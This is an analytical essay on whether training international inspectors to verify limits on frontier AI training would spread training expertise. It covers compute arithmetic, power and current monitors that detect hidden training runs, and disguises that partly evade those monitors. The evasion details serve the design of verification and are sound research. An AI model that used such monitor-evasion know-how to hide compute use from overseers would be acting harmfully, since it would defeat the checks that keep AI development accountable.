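# Verification Expertise as Dual-Use Knowledge: Does Teaching States to Inspect AI Training Teach Them to Do It?

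## What would AI inspectors check, and why might training them be risky?

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, by inspection, measurement or other evidence. Nuclear treaties have relied on it for decades. For artificial intelligence, it is so far a research field and a set of proposals, many of which concern the training of the most capable models. An agreement to limit such training would need inspectors who can tell whether a company or government is complying. They would have to know something about how these models are built, and that knowledge might help their own country build one.

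A model of this type is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run the function on a huge amount of text, images or practice problems, measure the error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. When it ends, the same chips can run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Compute is the processing power used for either activity. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

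That total is the product of four numbers: how many chips work on the run, how many operations each can do per second, what share of that speed they achieve, and how many seconds the run lasts. For example, 20,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can also estimate the total from the model itself. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so 500 billion weights and 23 trillion tokens also come to about 7 × 10^25. Someone who has both figures can check one against the other. The first method requires counting the chips, timing the run and estimating the share of rated speed achieved, while the second requires the sizes of the model and its data set, which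 developers often keep secret.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes the case for building verification around compute. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and according to the board the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. The training happens in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Chips can't be copied like files, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Examining the inside of a finished model is much less promising, because the board judges current techniques inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outsider.

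### Three claims an inspector might check

The simplest claim an inspector might check is that a training run's total FLOP stayed below an agreed limit. To confirm it, the inspector needs the number of chips, the hours they ran, and some assurance that no second site contributed. That assurance is difficult to get. The board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, and that someone could smuggle or tamper with chips before they reach the inspected site.

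A different claim is that certain chips only run models and do not train them. A country that had agreed to pause training could then keep serving its existing models to hospitals and businesses. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, includes this claim among its examples in the post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The two uses overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts at a problem and training then rewards the better ones, so part of the training run is itself inference.

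Amodo's list also includes the most demanding of the three claims, that a training run follows code and data the parties agreed on beforehand. Verifying this would let a treaty permit some types of large run and forbid others. It would also bring inspectors closest to learning how to train the model, since code and data are most of what a rival would want to see. Amodo proposes letting outsiders check a narrow set of claims while the developer withholds the weights, the data and everything else. The firm sells into this market, so its optimism deserves some skepticism, but the work it reports is modest: a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, and an adversarial test site at another start-up, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the failures too.

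The methods for checking any of this fall into three groups. A state can use national intelligence to gather information without the other side's consent, from satellite pictures, electricity use or informants. On-site access lets inspectors enter the building to count chips, read logs and question staff. Hardware-based methods rely on devices in or beside the chips that record what the chips do and make the record hard to falsify. The board adds legal protection for whistleblowers and audit trails secured by cryptography.

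How much of the work people would have to do depends on the hardware, and experts disagree widely about how soon it could be ready. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" for a hardware system good enough to use between states. Even if things go well, the board expects sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips, and it would start with self-reporting and audit trails. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on human judgement, unless the parties settled for something very light. In one light version the board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company that supplies the compute confirms the notice before switching on the machines.

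### Where things stand in late 2026

Demand for such tools now comes from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon had 1,171. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but the companies themselves did not sign. The signatories' premise is that no company or country will slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. They do not mention verification or inspections. Amodo later read the statement as being about these, which is plausible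 because a common pace would be hard to rely on if nobody could check it.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but with a narrower scope than inspection. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual term. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the Chinese readout gave few details. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models,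 according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they differed on how to govern AI. According to the official account, President Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for lasting human control of the technology (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the same gathering of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but checking this would be harder than counting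 chips.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed something broader, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain has not yet said who the experts would be or what access they would have. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, so Britain has already decided to spread checking skills abroad on a small scale.

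The same month, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), the most direct treatment of what the two leading powers might check of each other. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and discuss how to turn broad aims into claims concrete enough to check. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before either government could accept them.

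None of these documents gives one state's inspectors the right to enter another state's data centres. Domestic oversight is further along. The UN board notes that the EU, the US and China all have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers. But a regulator auditing companies at home does not have to convince a rival government, and it does not educate foreign visitors. What follows about AI inspectors is therefore inference, and the documented cases come mostly from nuclear inspection.

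### The dilemma

Suppose a treaty does limit frontier training runs, and its members have to decide how many countries should have people able to check. The worry about answering "many" goes like this:

1. States trust findings about a training run only if many of them can judge those findings for themselves.
2. Judging the findings takes expertise in training.
3. That expertise raises a state's own ability to train frontier models.
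4. Each further state with that ability is a harm, and one that the agreement was meant to prevent.

If all four premises hold, verification broad enough to earn trust undermines its own aim. Answering "few" also has a drawback, because most members would then depend on findings they cannot judge. The four-step form is a reconstruction, as the works above touch on the steps separately but do not connect them. Later sections test each premise, but some weak points are already apparent.

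Premise 1 has support from the UN board, which wants a common, trusted source of information and observes that it may be hard to find a third party everyone trusts to do the auditing. States would therefore want inspectors of their own, but how many states must be satisfied depends on the agreement. A treaty between the United States and China alone would have to satisfy only two, and both already have companies that train models at or near the frontier. Each side's inspectors might learn the other's secrets, but neither country would be learning to train large models for the first time. The dilemma is serious mainly for agreements that include states with no frontier developer, and most members of any global treaty would be such states.

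Whether premise 2 holds depends on the claim being checked. Comparing a developer's notice with a supplier's record of chip-hours is closer to accountancy than to machine learning, but deciding whether a log came from running the declared training code or a disguised variant draws more on machine learning.

Premise 3 depends on uplift, which is how much closer a piece of knowledge brings a state to a capability, compared with what it could have learned anyway. Research papers, hired engineers and freely downloadable models already teach a good deal, so a course for inspectors provides uplift only if it teaches something beyond these sources. A state also needs hardware, and even with fifty excellent inspectors it cannot carry out a frontier run without a large stock of advanced chips. The premise is almost certainly true in the weak sense that the expertise helps a little, but the argument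 works only if it helps a lot.

Many governments would reject Premise 4 outright. The UN board counts wider sharing of AI technology and a fairer distribution of its benefits among the things verification could make possible. Someone can want AI's benefits to spread without wanting twenty countries to be able to train frontier models, but a government that is told it may not learn how is unlikely to give that distinction much weight. The premise is strongest if an agreement collapses, because each state with the ability then becomes another entrant in a race, whereas unused ability does limited damage while the agreement holds.

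The dilemma depends on two thresholds. Let *m* be the smallest number of states that must be able to judge the findings before the rest accept them, and let *k* be the largest number that can acquire the expertise before the added danger outweighs the benefits of verification. There is a dilemma only if *m* is greater than *k*, and nobody has measured either. Proposals for resolving it generally either lower *m*, by letting states trust a finding without understanding AI training, or raise *k*, by letting inspectors do their work with less transferable knowledge.

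### Four risks of working with a rival

A neighbouring question has had a more careful answer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what kinds of safety research two rival powers could share without giving away too much. They name four risks:

- Joint work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones, because some safety techniques also make models better. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
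- It may help the rival more than it helps the leader, through the results themselves or through the access and resources that come with the project.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. Two countries that want to estimate the danger of AI cyberattacks on power grids, say, may have to describe their power grids.
- It may give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a hidden way in (a backdoor) in software that both sides will use.

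Bucknall and colleagues then assess four fields of research against these risks: verification, shared protocols such as safety standards, common infrastructure such as computing clusters, and methods for evaluating models. They judge the first two less challenging for rivals than the last two.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification less risky because it mostly confirms or refutes a claim somebody has already made. Confirming that a named model was trained on a named data set reveals much less than finding out what data the model was trained on. A method for verifying how much compute a training run used probably wouldn't advance anyone's frontier capabilities, and the parties can restrict the checks to facts all of them already know. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly over their territory with cameras, but only with certified sensors of a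 fixed resolution. Evaluation is riskier because a good evaluator knows how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" was useful to testers, and developers then built it into products. By this ranking, Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise is on the riskier side, since much of that expertise is in evaluation.

The paper describes several risks of verification. Inspectors in a data centre could learn what hardware it contains, where that hardware is vulnerable and which security systems protect it. Designing verification devices may require deep knowledge of existing chips, which states prefer to keep from rivals. A partner who helps build the mechanism could also leave a backdoor in it and later pretend to comply. The paper proposes reducing this last risk by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders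 to find flaws.

All this is expert judgement, supported by examples but not measurements, and the paper does not claim to list every risk. The later Safe AI Forum paper is not independent support for cooperation on verification, because Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann helped write both.

The larger difficulty in applying Bucknall and colleagues' reassurance to the dilemma is that they assess joint research, with the United States and China as their case study. They consider what information passes between the parties when one checks the other's claim, whereas Premise 3 is about what the inspector had to learn beforehand. An inspector may report a single number that reveals nothing, yet have needed long training, perhaps beside engineers who run such systems, to know whether to believe it. An American or Chinese inspector could get much of that training at home, but an inspector from a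 country with no frontier developer would have to get it abroad.

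## What do inspectors need to know that developers also know?

Whether an inspector's training would also serve a developer depends on the inspector's job. Counting chips in a data centre and reading a developer's training code are both inspection, but only reading the code resembles the work of building a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes these tasks in unusual detail. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. It describes methods but says very little about staff, so any claim about what an inspector would have to study is an inference from the tasks.

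Inspectors bring some knowledge to a site and may learn more there. Premise 2 of the dilemma, that judging the findings takes expertise in AI training, concerns only the knowledge they bring. Premise 3, that this expertise raises a state's own ability to train AI, is more worrying if inspectors also learn something new on site. For some tasks, the amount they bring and the amount they learn differ greatly.

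| Task | What the inspector must know | Who knows it at the developer | Is it public? | What the inspector might learn on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating and counting chips | Chip types, stock records, seals, cameras, signs of tampering | Purchasing and data-centre staff | Yes | Site layout, hardware, security systems |
| Reading power and network data | Metering, signal processing, how chips draw power and exchange data | Data-centre and hardware engineers | Mostly, though some chip connections are proprietary | How large and how busy the cluster is; very fine readings can give away a model's architecture |
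| Telling training from use | The phases of a training step, the trace each phase leaves, likely disguises | Engineers who run training jobs | The phases are; a new disguise is not | When the developer trains, and for how long |
| Estimating total FLOP | The formula, chip speeds, plausible efficiency | Engineers who plan and speed up runs | The formula is; the best achievable efficiency is only partly | Model size, amount of data, efficiency |
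| Re-running samples of declared training | How to run another team's code and judge small numerical differences | Engineers who restart and debug runs | Mostly | Code, settings, data and weights, unless something shields them |
| Reviewing code and data | What normal, new and suspicious methods look like | Researchers who design the methods | Textbook methods are; the newest often are not | The methods themselves |
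| Testing the finished model | How to get a model's best performance and recognise a dangerous result | Evaluation and fine-tuning teams | Partly; some tests draw on weapons secrets | What the model can do and where it is weak |

Counting chips is the easy case, because a person could master the cameras, seals and secret keys involved without ever having trained a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could immediately start physical inspections, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. Chips could instead prove their rough location remotely by how quickly they answer servers around the world, but this requires better protection for each chip's secret key than current chips probably have.

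Inspectors also see little that would help a rival developer. Baker and colleagues rate a list of who owns which chips as much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because the record would contain the developer's weights and algorithms. The list could help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

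### Confirming and discovering

Bucknall and colleagues favour verification because confirming a declared fact reveals less than discovering an unknown one. The difference also affects how much skill an inspector needs. Without a declaration, the inspector must work out what happened, whereas a declaration already contains the answers to the hard questions.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is a good example. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting existing models to specialist fields, describes how its developers tried several rates in short pilot runs. They found that high rates made training unstable and low ones made it too slow, and kept the rate that gave the lowest stable error. An inspector who re-runs part of such a training job reads the rate off the declaration and does not need to know why it is a good one. A developer has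 to make many choices like this, and some of the failed attempts are expensive.

Checking a training run can also take far less compute than doing it. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which the developer saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) throughout the run, and the inspector repeats the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose a declared run has 1,000 of these segments and 50 are false. The chance that 60 random picks all miss the false ones is about 0.95^60, or 5 per cent. The inspector would catch the lie about 95 per cent of the time while repeating only 6 per cent of the work.

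If only one or two segments were false, though, the same sample would probably miss them, so Baker and colleagues want to run tests that need little compute on every segment. They also point out that a reproducible record can still be fabricated, so the inspector needs evidence that the developer could not have produced it in any other way. They list many possible tests, such as requiring a random order for the training data, or checking that each checkpoint has memorised the data it was last trained on. It is unclear which tests would be enough. Running them could become routine once researchers have invented them.

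Re-running samples requires fairly little skill from inspectors, but it could teach them a lot unless some technical barrier keeps the contents hidden. For example, an inspector who reads the learning rate off a declaration learns something the developer needed pilot runs to find.

Some checks also go beyond what the developer has declared. Bucknall and colleagues note that formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties the developers did not know about. A larger problem is that verifying a limit on training also requires showing that nobody carried out an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate goal from checking the declarations, and divide it into looking for undeclared work in known data centres and looking for hidden data centres. At known sites, an inspector can do much of the search by subtracting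 the time used for declared and checked work from the total time the chips were busy. If that work accounts for nearly all of the total, too little chip time remains for a forbidden run.

### The FLOP check, worked through

The subtraction starts from the rule of six operations per weight per token. Two of the six come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. Engineers usually call the weights parameters, so the formula reads:

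Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and says that 16,000 chips did the work. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and achieved 40 per cent of that speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. The inspector calculates:

- Work declared: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
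- Speed of the cluster: 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Time needed: (3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days

The declaration is consistent with electricity meter readings that show the chips were busy for about 65 days. If the readings show 100 days, the other 35 are unexplained, and at the same speed that is enough time for another 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of the declared run. The developer might reply that the run went badly and achieved only 26 per cent utilisation, which would also explain the 100 days.

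A clerk could learn this arithmetic in an afternoon. Outsiders already do it without any access. For example, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, estimates the FLOP used to train published language models from their documentation and accompanying papers. An inspector who receives the secret inputs, above all the numbers of parameters and tokens, learns something about the model but not how to train it.

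Utilisation is harder to judge. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the type of work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, and about 50 per cent is common in training. An inspector who assumes 50 per cent in the example will conclude that the declared run needed only 52 days, and an honest developer who achieved 40 per cent will have to explain the extra 13 days. If the inspector accepts a claim of 40 per cent from a developer who actually reaches 50, the developer will have enough spare capacity for a hidden run a quarter of the size of the declared one.

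Inspectors need some knowledge about utilisation that developers have and textbooks only partly cover. Baker and colleagues presume that AI companies have much of this expertise, since the companies work hard to raise their own utilisation. One remedy the paper suggests for false alarms is to help an honest but inefficient developer reach the assumed level, which it acknowledges would be technology transfer. It treats the gain as limited enough to tolerate, because a team already at 50 per cent utilisation cannot even double its speed. A team at 10 per cent could gain much more, and it is more likely to be in a country that is new to large training runs.

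### Where the simple formula fails

The factor of six suits dense models, in which every token passes through nearly all the parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) justifies using it on that ground. Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only a few of their parts, so the formula should use the number of parameters active per token. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters in the example were active, the run would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector who used the total instead would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

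Reinforcement learning complicates the count further, because the model generates its own training data. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives about two FLOP per parameter for generating a token and about six for learning from it. Inspectors also have to count the tokens in attempts the developer discards, because generating them uses compute. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives eight FLOP per parameter per token for GRPO, a method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, and 14 for PPO, which adds a second model to estimate how well the first is doing. *Understanding Reasoning* breaks down GRPO's compute differently, and its items add up to about ten.

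These differences matter when a run is close to a limit. If the 400-billion-parameter model also went through two trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, a factor of eight would add 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18 per cent of the original run, and a factor of 14 would add 1.1 × 10^25, or 31 per cent. A treaty would have to specify which counting convention to use. Otherwise, two competent inspectors could look at the same records and disagree about whether the developer had exceeded the limit.

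Chips run faster with low-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers. If the chips in the example also doubled their speed, they could finish the run in about 33 days. An operation on whole numbers is not a FLOP, so a limit that counts only FLOPs would miss it. A former US reporting rule avoided this by counting both kinds of operation towards its threshold of 10^26.

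The formula also doesn't account for any existing model a developer started with. The *Thomson* developers trained existing models further on 200 billion tokens, one seventy-fifth of the amount in the example. An inspector could verify that number and still not know how much compute went into the original models. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to include the earlier training.

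All these corrections come from published papers. To apply them, an inspector needs to understand how models work, perhaps at the level of a good graduate course, but doesn't need a developer's trade secrets.

### What the meters can show

Measuring power takes very different skills from training a model, which makes it attractive for inspections, but it can miss hidden work. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the chip's voltage, where the data is stored and even the numbers being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that even a perfectly accurate power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. This figure is an upper bound, but one schedule they designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%.

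When Kimpson and colleagues applied all the extra restrictions they considered, the bound fell to 0.059. One of these restrictions lets the inspector re-run the declared work under observed conditions. Their result matters for the dilemma because an inspector learns very little about training from the meter alone, but the meter becomes a strong check only when combined with a task that exposes much more.

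Power meters are better at identifying the type of work than at measuring the amount. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls accordingly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks this rhythm with a technique borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, so a sonar engineer would be better qualified to run the check than most people who train models. The technique detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise tested evaded detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs, but in small-scale tests it required about twice as much compute, or more, for the same result. The power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

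Network data is less promising for now. Baker and colleagues consider devices that copy a sample of the traffic between servers. The most important step is using those copies to show that the cluster ran only the declared code, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the work requires researchers who understand both the hardware and the training software.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to detect training without knowing what training looks like. The method tests whether a chip's current resembles the work its operator declared. Kimpson recorded one Nvidia H200 chip while it sat idle and while it ran a small model, and fitted a statistical detector to those recordings alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, disguised or not. Over a full test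 day, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of declared work.

This lets inspectors check declared work instead of having to identify unknown work, and the person who watches for alarms needs to know almost nothing about training. Any undeclared work can set off an alarm, so an alarm does not prove a violation, and somebody then has to investigate. The experiment also used only a single chip, a model about two thousand times smaller than the one in the worked example, and disguises that did not adapt to the detector.

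### When the inspector has to know the methods

But a cheating state chooses its training methods, and inspectors have to keep up. It will use whatever its best engineers have recently devised rather than the methods taught in the inspector's course, and an inspector who has never worked with such methods may examine them and see nothing wrong.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained software to tell AI training from AI use by a chip's electrical current, using recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The software classified undisguised work correctly 97 per cent of the time, even for models that were not in its training data. Disguised training was harder to detect, and a new disguise was a bigger obstacle than a new model. When the software was trained on three disguises and tested on the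 fourth and most difficult, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When it was trained on all four disguises and only the model was new, it detected 86 to 100 per cent.

Gargiulo and Kulp then raised detection of the difficult disguise to at least 98 per cent by adding a test for the moment when training changes the weights. They could add it because they understood what happens inside a training step. Textbooks explain this, but it takes practice to know which part of the step a cheat will try to get round.

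Kimpson's detector has a similar weakness. If the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or contaminated by training, the detector can fail to flag hidden training. As Kimpson puts it, "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". Inspectors therefore have to test the detector with real training, which somebody has to write so that it resembles the declared work as closely as a cheat's would.

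In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss. Under these conditions, what inspectors know would quickly go out of date. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but an inspectorate that trained its staff only once in ten years would do badly even under milder ones.

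Code review is where the objection is most convincing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector check whether the code has the structure of gradient descent, the standard training procedure:

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), where g_i = ∇L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

W_i is the weights at step i, X_i is the data used in that step, f is the model, L is the measure of its error, and u is a short rule that turns the gradients g (which show how the error responds to each weight) into a change in the weights. Any student of machine learning could check this structure, and it prevents a developer from simply copying finished weights into place. But f and L can still vary widely, so the reviewer has to concentrate on them. Because they contain the model's design and training objective, the review exposes the method itself.

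Reviewing data involves a similar problem. The inspector can trace samples to their sources or check whether the text has the expected statistical properties. The second check requires knowing what developers currently train on, which changes. Baker and colleagues warn that innovation, including in machine-written training data, can make a legitimate data set look strange. They also suggest that a capable AI model could inspect the code and data. That would reduce the number of people who see them, but states would have to trust the model, and judging whether it had inspected them properly would also take expertise.

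Testing a finished model overlaps with developers' skills in a different way. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties: confirming that the developer has handed over the right model, keeping both sides' secrets, and finding tests that measure what they are supposed to. They consider the science of such tests immature. Two years later, their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, wrote in its *Summary* that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Testers' skill at getting the best performance out of a model carries over to product development, but it is of little use for planning a training run or keeping 16,000 chips working together for two months.

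Separating the design of detectors from their use partly answers the objection about disguises. The person who designs a detector has to know how a cheat might train, but the person who installs it and reports its alarms does not, just as nuclear inspectors do not need to have invented their radiation detectors. An inspectorate could therefore employ a few dozen people with current knowledge of training and several hundred without it. This would help with the worry about spreading expertise but much less with trust, because a state that cannot judge the designers' work has to take it on faith that no alarm means no cheating. Fewer people would need developer-level knowledge, but some of those who do must work for states that do not trust each other.

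### How much overlap there is

Premise 2 is false for most of the hours inspectors would work under a simple FLOP limit. Counting chips, metering power and working out the declared total require almost none of the skills used in training, apart from judging utilisation. Checking that chips are only running existing models is nearly as safe if the inspector just compares their activity with the declared work, but less so if the inspector has to think of new ways to disguise training. Re-running samples takes moderate skill, most of which is public, and the danger comes from what the inspector sees.

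Inspectors and developers share the most knowledge in reviewing code and data and in anticipating novel training, and noticeably less in testing models. An agreement that permits only approved training methods would depend heavily on these tasks, so Premise 2 is largely true for it. Premise 3 then becomes relevant, although it still needs evidence that the knowledge would greatly help a state develop AI. A government that wants verification to teach as little as possible therefore has a reason to prefer a crude limit on quantity to a well-targeted rule about methods, even if the latter would do more for safety.

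## How far would that knowledge take a state towards its own frontier model?

Suppose a state's inspectors have learned to read training code, and the state owns 5,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the declared run in the earlier example, would take about 208 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 16 years.

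The frontier is now closer to the second figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020.

Nobody would start a 16-year run, because a rival who waited for better methods would finish first. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, so waiting a year makes a run roughly four times as productive. A run that lasts L years and must end on a fixed date uses methods and chips that are L years old, so its value is proportional to L ÷ 4.05^L. That value peaks when L is about 0.71 years, which fits Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 months for the longest sensible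 run. A state that cannot buy newer chips gains less by waiting, so its limit is nearer 11 months. The largest run worth starting on 5,000 chips is therefore about 4.5 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the chips do nothing else.

The leading companies have far more than the 5,000 chips in the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (Nvidia chips roughly as fast as those in the example) at the end of 2025, which is nearly 350 times as many. The largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), whereas the 5,000 chips would need four months for one. China is short of capacity too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity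 of the world's largest.

Five thousand chips are cheap for a government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the cluster would cost about $160 million. Competing at the frontier costs far more. In *The Moonshot*, an essay from June 2026, Leicht guesses that a coalition of middle powers such as the EU, Canada and Australia would need $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier developer. More than half would go on about three million chips and the buildings to house them. Leicht warns that the numbers could be well off, but they would have to be hundreds of times too high for a few thousand chips to be enough.

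### Skill and secrets

General engineering skill helps the 5,000-chip state mainly by raising utilisation. If its former inspectors raised it from 40 to 50 per cent, the training run would take 12.7 years instead of 16. An unpublished method that got the same result from a tenth of the compute would cut the run from 16 years to 1.6. That is still about twice the longest sensible run, but the state could then close the gap by doubling its chips. A state short of chips would therefore gain a lot from an unpublished way to train with less compute, but little from general engineering skill.

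Savings of this size occur. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The whole field improves threefold a year on average, so it takes about two years to achieve a tenfold saving. An inspector would be more likely to see several modest improvements than one large one, but their effects multiply. Four independent methods that each removed 44 per cent of the compute would together cut it about tenfold.

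Epoch AI's figures for individual models, some of which it labels speculative, also suggest that methods matter a great deal. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, but scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's capability index. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Kimi K2.5's training run would take 34 days on 5,000 chips.

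Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more in larger runs, so a frontier company's secret method might save less on a small cluster. But the essay also reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Anyone who has seen a finished training recipe knows which experiments to skip, a saving that the arithmetic for the final run leaves out.

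Developers already guard such knowledge from outsiders. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaïa, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions kept outsiders from fully judging the finding, and METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. This case involved only one company and one evaluator, and no treaty.

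### A state with chips but no staff

The answer changes for a state that has plenty of hardware but few people who can use it. Suppose it owns 100,000 chips of the same speed, but its engineers achieve only 10 per cent utilisation. The table compares this state with the first one, and with what it could do at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Run | FLOP | 5,000 chips at 40% | 100,000 chips at 10% | 100,000 chips at 40% |
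|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 34 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| The earlier example | 3.6 × 10^25 | 208 days | 42 days | 10 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1 year | 76 days | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 8 years | 1.6 years | 145 days |
| A larger run | 10^27 | 16 years | 3.2 years | 289 days |

For this state, a 10^27 run is a bad idea without ordinary competence but feasible with it. The state would gain from the skills that barely help its neighbour: keeping thousands of chips busy, restarting failed jobs, and noticing early that a run has gone wrong. Inspectors who re-run declared work would pick up some of these skills. But much of this knowledge is learned by doing, and inspectors would probably get only part of it from reading another team's logs for a few weeks.

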